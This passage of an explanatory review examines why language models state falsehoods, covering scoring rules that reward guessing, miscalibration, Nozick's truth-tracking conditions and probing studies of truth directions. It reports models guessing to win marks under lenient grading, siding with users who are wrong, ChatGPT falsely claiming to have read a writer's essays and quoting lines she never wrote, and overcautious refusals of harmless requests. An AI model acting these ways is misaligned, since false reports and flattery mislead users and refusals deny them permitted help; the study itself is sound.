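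Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a scoring rule can affect how models behave even if no one trains on the test. This argument is about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure how much hallucination those incentives cause. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The link is more direct when a right-or-wrong score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

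Kalai and colleagues propose to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 here by mistake.) A model that has a probability q of being right can then expect

q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

points from answering. This is positive only if q is greater than 0.75. At 80% confidence the model gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 60% it loses 0.6. At exactly 75% answering and abstaining are worth the same. A blind guess at a birthday loses almost 3 points on average. The same calculation works for any t.

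Some school exams have long used penalties like this, and researchers have applied them to language models before. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an arrangement they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, whereas a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could hurt someone. Stating the penalty lets the same model adjust how readily it guesses. Otherwise, a model can do well only if it happens to be as cautious as the test's author wanted.

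Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard appeared to make every model worse. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although it also made fewer errors. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three models too. It also helped when the question stated that there was no penalty, but for that case they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

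Stating the penalty in the question also improved scores without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score was 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Grok 4 must have abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, because abstaining at random would have removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion and left the score near zero. Stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still answered far too often without the safeguard. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

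### Hallucination as one kind of miscalibration

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, extend the idea of miscalibration far beyond factual errors. For any failure they ask what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. They distinguish four kinds of mismatch:

- Probabilistic miscalibration occurs when a model's outputs don't follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. Asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Models told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure, but they don't produce heads at that rate.
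- Semantic miscalibration is a gap between how confident a model is in a claim and how likely the claim is to be correct. Hallucination belongs here. So does a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees.
- Distributional miscalibration occurs when a question has many good answers but the model keeps giving a few of them. In one study of image generators, 98% of the cookies they drew had the same shape.
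- Metacognitive miscalibration is a model's misjudgement of its own competence. A model may answer from memory when it should search, refuse a harmless request, or spend nearly 1,000 tokens working out 2 + 3.

Hu and colleagues argue that separate remedies for these failures don't fix the underlying problem. Retrieval, for example, can supply a missing fact but doesn't make the model better at separating what it has learned from what it hasn't. They also doubt that progress will solve the problem by itself, and cite a study of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in which larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

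They describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal" and say that miscalibration need not be the only root cause of these failures, but they don't always keep to this. In reply to the objection that the four kinds are separate problems, they say that all four share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that lasting progress requires targeting "this root". Their examples don't show that. A model may prefer the number 7 because its training text reflects people's preference for it, whereas it invents a birthday because the text doesn't contain the right one. Removing the preference for 7 wouldn't stop the model from inventing birthdays.

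The framework is still useful for deciding what to measure, since accuracy alone doesn't reveal overconfidence. But almost any failure can be described as producing one distribution when another was wanted, so the fact that a failure fits the framework is only weak evidence about its cause.

### Whether false statements are inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no method can eliminate hallucination, which would limit what better training can do. The proof uses diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

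They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They list the models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and list all possible questions as s0, s1, s2 and so on. They then define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

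The proof defines the correct answers after the models have produced theirs. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of truths that the model would get wrong. It doesn't show that the actual truths are such a set, or that anyone will ask the questions the model gets wrong. It also applies to every computer program that answers questions, including one that only adds, because one can define a world in which its sums are wrong.

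Xu and colleagues' more practical point is that a model will fail on problems that require more computing time than it has. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes a number of steps that doubles each time n grows by one, so any model with a tighter limit on its running time will fail when n is large enough. This limit is real, but it explains little about why models get birthdays wrong or invent references.

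Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone can build a model that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the instruction to say "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that get outside knowledge from a database. A model can also abstain when a problem is too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

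Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, show that the proof matters little in practice, even for models that always answer. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but almost no one would notice. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a false answer can come as close to zero as one likes. This holds whatever the structure of language or of the facts, but "enough" data could be far more than exists. The result shows that diagonalization doesn't explain the errors of real models, but not that developers can remove them.

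The reply about abstention is correct, but the database model avoids false statements by abstaining so often that it is nearly useless. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. A developer can always reduce false answers by accepting more abstentions, so it matters how many right answers are lost as well.

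### Whether "valid" already assumes truth

The theorem does not assume that language models have any concern for truth, though critics who think they have none may suspect that it does, because it begins by dividing texts into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues make this division themselves in order to count errors, and the model is never given it. They build the judge from the model's ordinary probabilities, and nothing in the proof requires the model to have a concept of validity.

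The proof doesn't depend on truth, because Kalai and colleagues allow E, the set of errors, to be any subset of the plausible texts. One could train a model on a totalitarian party's publications and define a valid statement as one that agrees with the party line. The same inequality would give a lower bound on how often the model departs from that line. The only link to truth is the assumption that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains falsehoods, and a model that matched it perfectly would repeat them as often as they appear.

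This part of the statistical argument therefore supports the indifference view in one respect. It shows that pretraining a model to match text produces falsehoods even when all the text is true. Holders of the statistical view can accept this, because their claim that the errors are predictable and reducible is compatible with pretrained models being indifferent to truth.

The scoring rule is harder to reconcile with the claim that models are indifferent to truth, because its marks depend on what is true. Both sides use the example of a bluffing student. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's student doesn't care whether the remarks are correct, while Kalai and colleagues' student guesses to get marks, because blanks earn nothing, and would stop if wrong answers lost enough marks. To do well under the new rule, a model must internally distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that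 are not. Grok 4 improved when a penalty was stated, which suggests that it makes this distinction, although its negative scores at higher penalties show that it used the distinction poorly.

### Errors on well-known facts

The bound from single mentions doesn't cover common facts. The training text names each country's capital many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't predict any errors. This fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong. But models also make errors about facts that many texts mention. Medical texts presumably describe the danger of combining Paxlovid with verapamil more than once, yet ChatGPT missed it.

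Invented references are the hardest case for this view. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on the author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala concluded in their first paper that inventing references is not statistically necessary, and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else they learn. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database built from the same training text.

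The general theorem also applies to these errors, since it holds for any cause of bad judgement. But it predicts a high error rate only if there is an independent reason to expect the model to judge badly. For unmentioned birthdays, counts from the training data provide that reason. For a well-known drug interaction or a much-cited paper, the statistical view offers several possible causes, such as limited capacity or false training text, but no way to calculate how often the model will be wrong.

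## The view that models track truth in part, without its governing what they say

The statistical view is weakest at explaining false answers about facts that the training text repeats many times. The partial-tracking view allows two explanations. The model may not have learned the fact, for example because the fact changed after training, or it may have learned the fact but still say something false.

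### Nozick's conditions and the dose of a common drug

Robert Nozick published his theory of knowledge in 1981, and *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988) is an abridged version. On this theory, a person S knows a statement p if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Both are subjunctive, meaning they concern what would happen in other situations. Sensitivity concerns the situations where p is false that are otherwise most like the actual one. Adherence concerns nearby situations where p is still true but other details differ. Nozick says that the belief "tracks the truth" when both conditions hold.

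Nozick uses a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman to show why adherence is needed even though p is true and S already believes it. Someone kills a country's dictator, the newspapers report it, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and keeps believing the truth. This belief is sensitive, but the person would have dropped it on hearing the denials, as everyone else did. It therefore lacks adherence, and Nozick concludes that the person doesn't know that the dictator is dead.

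Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and it gives the usual limit of 4 grams. Whether chatbots have beliefs is disputed, so "states" can replace "believes" in the conditions. The limit is 4 grams and the chatbot states it, so only the two subjunctive conditions remain to be checked.

If regulators had set the limit at 3 grams decades ago, leaflets and textbooks would give 3 grams, and a model trained on them would almost certainly do the same, so its answer is sensitive to a change of this kind. If regulators had lowered the limit last month, a model trained earlier would still give 4 grams unless it searched for a current leaflet. Nozick does not specify exactly which situations are closest to the actual one, so whether the chatbot's answer counts as sensitive depends on when we suppose the dose changed.

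A user's mistake tests adherence instead. The limit is still 4 grams, but the user writes that it is 6 and asks how to space the tablets. If the chatbot plans a day around 6 grams, it resembles the person who missed the denials, because it gives the right figure only when nobody contradicts it. Its answer to the neutral question shows that the model has the correct limit, so more training text about paracetamol might not help.

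Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Their main reason is the odd consequence that a man could know that he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. If he were such a victim, he would still believe that he wasn't. This counts against Nozick's definition of knowledge, but his conditions can still describe what a chatbot's answer depends on.

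Many philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires that p be true in all nearby situations in which S believes it. If the paracetamol limit was never close to changing, the chatbot's answer meets this condition even though the chatbot would have missed a change. That may be enough for someone with a headache, but not for a hospital that relies on the chatbot to reflect new warnings.

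### What a model inherits and what it can correct

Reynolds asks which facts can affect a model's output and how, rather than whether the model has knowledge. This depends on more than the model, so Reynolds considers the whole arrangement that produces the output, including any documents, tools and human reviewers that can affect it. An arrangement's truth-tracking profile describes the routes by which facts constrain its output, such as measurement, written records or practical failure, and how those routes check one another.

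A model's output has what Reynolds calls derivative answerability when the model inherits the effects of corrections that people made by checking the facts. Live answerability requires a route by which a new discrepancy with the facts can still affect the output. A model can learn the old paracetamol limit in training, but it needs such a route to reflect last month's limit.

A live route doesn't guarantee that errors get corrected. Reynolds lists five requirements for corrective control, the ability to detect and repair new errors. For a chatbot that searches for drug leaflets, they amount to the following:

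- The new limit must reach the system, which it won't if the search returns last year's leaflet.
- The system must register that the leaflet disagrees with its draft answer.
- The check must be sufficiently independent. A second copy of the model, working from memory, might repeat the mistake.
- The discrepancy must be specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The answer must improve as a result, and in time to matter.

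Reynolds illustrates the last requirement with a thermometer connected to a separate monitor. The monitor correctly warns that the readings have drifted, but everyone ignores the warning, so the readings stay wrong. Similarly, a chatbot could retrieve the right leaflet and still state the old dose. If a user pastes in the new leaflet, the chatbot may give the right answer, but it will give the next user the old one unless something stores the correction.

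A technician can check a scale against a standard weight and correct any error, which makes later readings more accurate. A model with no live connection to what it describes is more like a figure copied from yesterday's database, which stays the same even if today's sample changes.

A person who repeats a pharmacist's advice without testing it can usually still say where it came from, withdraw it if the pharmacist turns out to be wrong, and take responsibility for passing it on. Reynolds argues that a model learns from what people have said but can't vouch for it as a witness can. Reynolds expects training to preserve the general patterns of a well-documented subject better than the details of who said what and where, so models should discuss such subjects competently while inventing quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. For the same reason, Reynolds expects retrieval to be especially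 good at reducing these inventions.

This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models lack the capacity to store so many titles. Reynolds adds a reason to expect models to lose exactly the details that readers need to check a claim, but does not measure how much of this detail training preserves.

### Meaning and belief without reliability

Some philosophers grant that chatbots produce meaningful statements without granting that the chatbots mean anything by them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, call meaning "a low bar". They argue that a sentence gets its meaning from the history of its words and the conventions of the language, so its producer needs no intentions or mind. In their view, people's words get their meaning the same way. For example, someone who intends to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still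 used the word "bat".

In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, Dr. X knows that Mary needs her medication at 6pm. At 5pm he looks at his watch, which stopped at 4pm, points to Mary's room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane, and at the wrong time. Stone and Stojnić use the case to show that what a sentence means can differ from what the speaker had in mind. It also shows that a speaker can have a true belief about when Mary needs her medication and still say something untrue.

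Stone and Stojnić's main example of a chatbot going wrong is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, although it had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić can call these statements false because they take the words in their ordinary sense. But the statements were meaningful even though they did not depend at all on what the essays contained.

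*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, and that there is preliminary evidence that some have. The paper offers this account as a way to explain models' behaviour and intervene on it, neither of which requires their statements to be reliable.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a model to have something like beliefs. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot represent truth. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people still track the truth in some domains. Likewise, a model might track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude only that this is possible, and accept that models may turn out to have no beliefs.

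Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
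- Coherence: it is logically consistent and survives rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in working out what to output.

A representation can be both accurate and coherent without being a representation of truth. For example, a representation of what most Westerners believe could meet both standards on settled facts.

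Herrmann and Levinstein imagine testing whether a model uses its internal representation of truth by asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers then alter the model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

A model can use a true belief without stating it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller. A model could therefore meet all four standards and still make false statements, with or without anything like an intention to deceive. In Nozick's terms, its internal representations would satisfy sensitivity and adherence, but its statements would fail one or both.

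Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that the more capable a model is, the better an inferred belief generally predicts its outputs. This makes it harder to dismiss talk of belief as a figure of speech. But a false belief can predict outputs just as well as a true one, so the result doesn't show that these models track the truth.

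### How this view differs from the other two

People who hold the partial-tracking view can agree with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that the sampling loop never checks an answer against the world, but they draw a different conclusion from this. Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution shows that a training goal other than truth doesn't settle what a model represents. Reynolds also locates the fault differently, since a bullshitter could find out the facts but doesn't care, whereas a model asked about last month's dose may have no way to find out.

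This view differs from the statistical view when facts change. Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that facts stay fixed, so a model that had memorized every drug dose would never be wrong about one. But regulators could change a dose, and a test of the model's accuracy or calibration the week before would not have revealed the problem.

The two views also give different explanations of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with users even when they are wrong, as with the 6-gram limit. Hu and colleagues class it as a mismatch between confidence and correctness. Reynolds argues that training on human ratings can make a model track approval accurately, when users need it to track the facts. If Reynolds is right, making the model's confidence more accurate would not necessarily stop it from siding with users who are wrong.

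### Whether the view is only a verbal compromise

One could object that "partial tracking" is only a name for what the other two camps already accept. Hicks and colleagues concede that ChatGPT may track truth indirectly, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors where the training text lacks the facts. Worse, the view seems to fit any result, since its defenders can count right answers as tracking and wrong answers as the limits of tracking.

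Reynolds considers the related objection that models simply do better when they have more relevant information, so talk of routes adds nothing. Reynolds replies that the information explanation can also fit any result if "information" includes whatever turned out to help. A fair comparison must specify in advance what information each system receives and which improvements each theory predicts.

For one such test, Reynolds proposes two sets of medical questions. Guidelines or other records contain the answers to the first set, while the second requires something new, such as a current measurement from a patient. The theory predicts that retrieval will mainly help with the first set, and a measuring tool with questions that need a measurement. It would count against the theory if retrieval alone helped equally with both sets. Reynolds concedes, however, that a theory based on relevant information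 could make the same prediction.

Another proposed test separates the theories better. Two checking programs receive the same information and are equally accurate on their own, but one comes from the same family as the model it checks and the other was trained separately. Reynolds predicts that the checker whose errors overlap less with the model's will correct more of them. If only the information the checkers receive matters, there should be no difference. Reynolds has so far tested the analysis only on simulated data, so the reply shows that the theory is falsifiable, but not yet that it is right.

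Researchers can also test whether a model can represent a fact without that fact governing what it says, by looking for cases in which the model's internal activity marks a statement as false but the model asserts it anyway. If models have no internal representations of whether statements are true, this part of the view fails and the indifference view gains support. If models have these representations but almost never contradict them, the statistical view is enough to explain the errors.

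### What each view leads one to expect

The table gives the indifference view in the version that can be tested, on which nothing in the process responds to truth.

| Question | Indifference view | Statistical view | Partial-tracking view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal activity separate true statements from false ones? | No, except where truth happens to coincide with plausibility. | Yes, for facts that the training text repeats or that follow a pattern the model can learn. | Yes, for many subjects, but perhaps in different ways for different subjects. |
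| When a model states a falsehood, does it have the right answer? | Only by accident. | Usually not. It guesses because training and tests reward guessing. | Often, but something else, such as the user's opinion, determines what it states. |
| What happens if wrong answers cost points? | The model sounds more cautious, but its caution doesn't single out its errors. | It abstains mostly where it would have been wrong. | It abstains more accurately on the kinds of question used in training, but may still miss new facts or defer to users. |
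| What happens if the model can search documents? | Changing a fact in the documents makes no systematic difference to the answer. | It makes fewer errors about rare facts. | It makes fewer errors where documents contain the answer, provided that it uses them, but gains little where the answer requires a new measurement. |
| Which errors should be hardest to remove? | Falsehoods that sound as plausible as the truth. | Errors about facts that the training text rarely or never states. | Errors about recent changes, and errors that the user's own wording invites. |

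## Do models represent whether a statement is true?

The three views make different predictions about whether a model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token and passes it to the next layer. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the numbers alone whether a statement the model has processed is true.

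### How researchers build a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They took most of the true statements from tables, for example "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by inserting a value from another row, such as 34. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the numbers that one layer computed. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, on five of the topics to predict from these numbers whether a statement was true. They tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorizing facts about that topic.

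The probe correctly classified 71% of the statements with OPT-6.7b, one of Meta's early models, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT directly, even after showing it several labelled examples, gave correct verdicts only 54% of the time. The probe also did well on sentences that a model had written.

Azaria and Mitchell explain why a model might write a sentence that can then be identified as false from the model's own internal activity. One reason is that the model produces one token at a time and can't go back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a likely opening because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but it is hard to finish correctly. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet.

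Most later probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the list of numbers for a statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability. If each list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is a direction in that space. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

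Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

### Truth directions

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave it pairs, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained it to minimize the average of

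(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the two statements. The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 cost 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, report that the method was often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. But it reached only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

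Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also used labelled statements, but only simple, uncontroversial ones. They studied three Llama 2 models. In the two larger ones, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the activity along a truth direction would change what the model said. The 13-billion-parameter model had to label statements about what Spanish words mean as TRUE or FALSE. While it processed the end of each statement, they added a truth direction they had found using statements about cities. This moved the model's verdicts on false translations 85% of the way towards those it normally gave on true ones. Subtracting the direction moved its verdicts on true translations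 97% of the way towards FALSE.

A model might merely separate likely text from unlikely text, as the indifference view predicts. Negated sentences help to test this because the likely word is often the false one. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements in which truth and likelihood diverge. However, in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction for likely text still moved the verdicts on false translations 70% of the way towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are also much more probable than false ones, but they don't fully explain it.

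Pretraining rewards prediction, not truth, but Azaria and Mitchell suggest that tracking whether a statement is true helps a model predict what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to precede a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" may precede a sentence about other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced a related effect in a very small model. In its training text, true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false statements with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, and only much later developed a direction separating true from false, which improved its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein had argued that truth tracking could arise in this way.

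### The problem of the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The probe correctly classified 83% of scientific facts but only 41% of their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53%. Their version of Burns and colleagues' method was between 50% and 57% accurate, usually because the probe had learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation. They concluded that the probes had found a feature that accompanies truth in simple statements but not in general.

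In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for why probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail on sentences with "not". They found two directions in a model's activations, one that separates true statements from false ones whatever their form, and another that reverses when a sentence is negated. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences mix the two. The paper's classifier, which separates the directions, correctly labelled 94% of simple statements.

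Poulis and colleagues showed that the answer also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that it classified nearly every true one as false and vice versa. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked well on both forms. The model seems to encode the link between Paris and France in early layers and to process "not" only later.

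### How far a truth direction reaches

For harder statements, there may be no single truth direction. In one task, Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these claims had an AUROC of 0.82, so the model's activity did separate true claims from false ones. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

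Asking the model whether a statement is correct can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one in many layers. The question also helped some probes generalise, and those trained on one-step arithmetic then classified simple facts perfectly. These results come from four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The study did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so a probe's poor score on three-step arithmetic might mean the model could not work out the sum.

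Some dependence on context is desirable. After reading that all of Anna's pets are cats, a model should treat "Anna has a dog" as false. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes generally respond to such premises, but often also to text that has no bearing on whether the statement is true. Shifting a model's representation of a premise along a truth direction also changed the conclusion's position along that direction, so models appear to use these directions when they draw inferences from a text. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context usually widens the gap between true and false statements, and that relevant context usually changes the representation more than random text does.

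A probe's output therefore partly reflects what the model represents as true given everything in the prompt. Irrelevant text affects it too, so the output is not a fixed record of what the model represents as true about the world.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Many of these probing studies use statements that researchers wrote. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead examines models' own answers and distinguishes two kinds of hallucination by how the model produces them.

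A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination, because the answer hardly depends on her name. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading link. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so a model can correctly say that he worked there, but the same link can lead it to say that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

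Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 such sentences to complete. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the connections that carry information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The threshold is strict, since some correct answers must also fall below their own average, so it may undercount associated errors.

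When a model knows little about a name, little information about the person reaches the point where it produces the answer. Its activity there is much the same across unfamiliar names, which makes these errors easy to recognize. For a familiar name like Obama, a lot of information reaches that point whether the answer is right or wrong, so the activity for associated hallucinations overlaps with that for correct answers. The best probe of Llama's activity separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure for associated ones was only 0.69. For Mistral the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability that Llama gave to its answer was no better than chance at identifying associated hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.49.

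Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. For the people and things with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so almost three in ten errors were associated. This helps to explain why models make mistakes about subjects that the training text covers at length, which the count of single mentions could not explain.

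Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to refuse when it would hallucinate. After training on unassociated examples, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated examples instead raised refusals of questions of that kind only to 33%.

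Part of the resemblance follows from the sorting method, which selects associated errors for their dependence on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation. They conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This also suggests that the direction Marks and Tegmark found may represent agreement with what the model has stored, rather than truth. Their statements were so simple that the models had almost certainly learned the right facts, so the two would look exactly the same.

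However, Cheang and colleagues probed the model's activity around the question, not its later assessment of a finished answer. A model might still mark "Obama was born in Chicago" as false when it reads the sentence back.

### Truth, or what people commonly say

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their uncontroversial statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect and still pass such tests, including "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Inaccurate labels add to the problem. In Azaria and Mitchell's data, for example, the claim that humans have five senses is labeled true, although it is a textbook simplification. On that item, a probe that detected textbook claims would score better than one that detected truth.

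The unsupervised method doesn't avoid the problem. The probability that most people believe a statement and the probability that they don't also add up to 1, so a probe for common belief could meet the requirement as well as a probe for truth. To tell the two probes apart, researchers need false statements that are widely believed, and models that have learned that those statements are false.

To test what probes detect, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models speak as characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Human reviewers checked the 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes failed, particularly at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character. The results suggest that many probes depend on features that merely accompany truth in their training data, and that data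 that breaks those links is needed.

### Whether models use what probes find

A probe can extract accurate information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The predictions are good and come entirely from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model's internal activity represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses that information, and the activity can be wrong.

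Marks and Tegmark's experiments show that you can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the model relies on the direction the probe has found. They used two methods to find a direction from the statements about cities and their negations, and the two directions classified Spanish translations about equally well. The first method subtracts the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding its direction produced the 85% shift in the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts. Adding the direction from the second method, logistic regression, shifted them only 33% of the way.

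The best evidence that a model can represent one thing and say another comes from *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, then judged whether their answers were correct. Jang and colleagues changed how the models had to express this judgement, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect, or by telling them to say "No" if it was correct.

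An ordinary linear probe became much less accurate under these instructions because it picked up the form of the reply along with the judgement. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues recorded the model's activity for the same answer under different instructions and subtracted one recording from the other. Since the answer was the same, the differences reflected the instructions. These differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which they removed from the probe.

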